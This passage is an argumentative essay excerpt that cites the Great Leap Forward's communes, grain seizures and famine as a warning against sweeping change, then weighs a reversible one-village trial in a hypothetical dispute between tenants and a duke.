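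Hasty abolition also harms people. In the second half of 1958, the Chinese Communist Party moved nearly all of the country's peasant households into about 26,000 communes. The communes took over private plots and replaced family kitchens with canteens, and many melted down the cooking pots for iron. Officials then exaggerated the harvest, and the state took far too much grain. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million. The grain seizures probably did more harm than the canteens, but when the canteens ran out of food, families were much less able to survive without their private plots and household stores. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959 and lost his post, and the Party didn't let the canteens close until 1961.

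The Chinese case is a good argument against changing everything at once and punishing anyone who reports problems, but a much weaker one against a trial in one village that the tenants can stop. The tenants should decide when it ends, because they will suffer most if the royalist is right about the bandits.

If the duke wants more time for research before any trial, the villagers could ask him to share the burden of waiting, for instance by suspending the fines and evictions until the historian has finished. He would then have a reason to want her to finish quickly. He might object, with some justification, that this amounts to starting the trial already.
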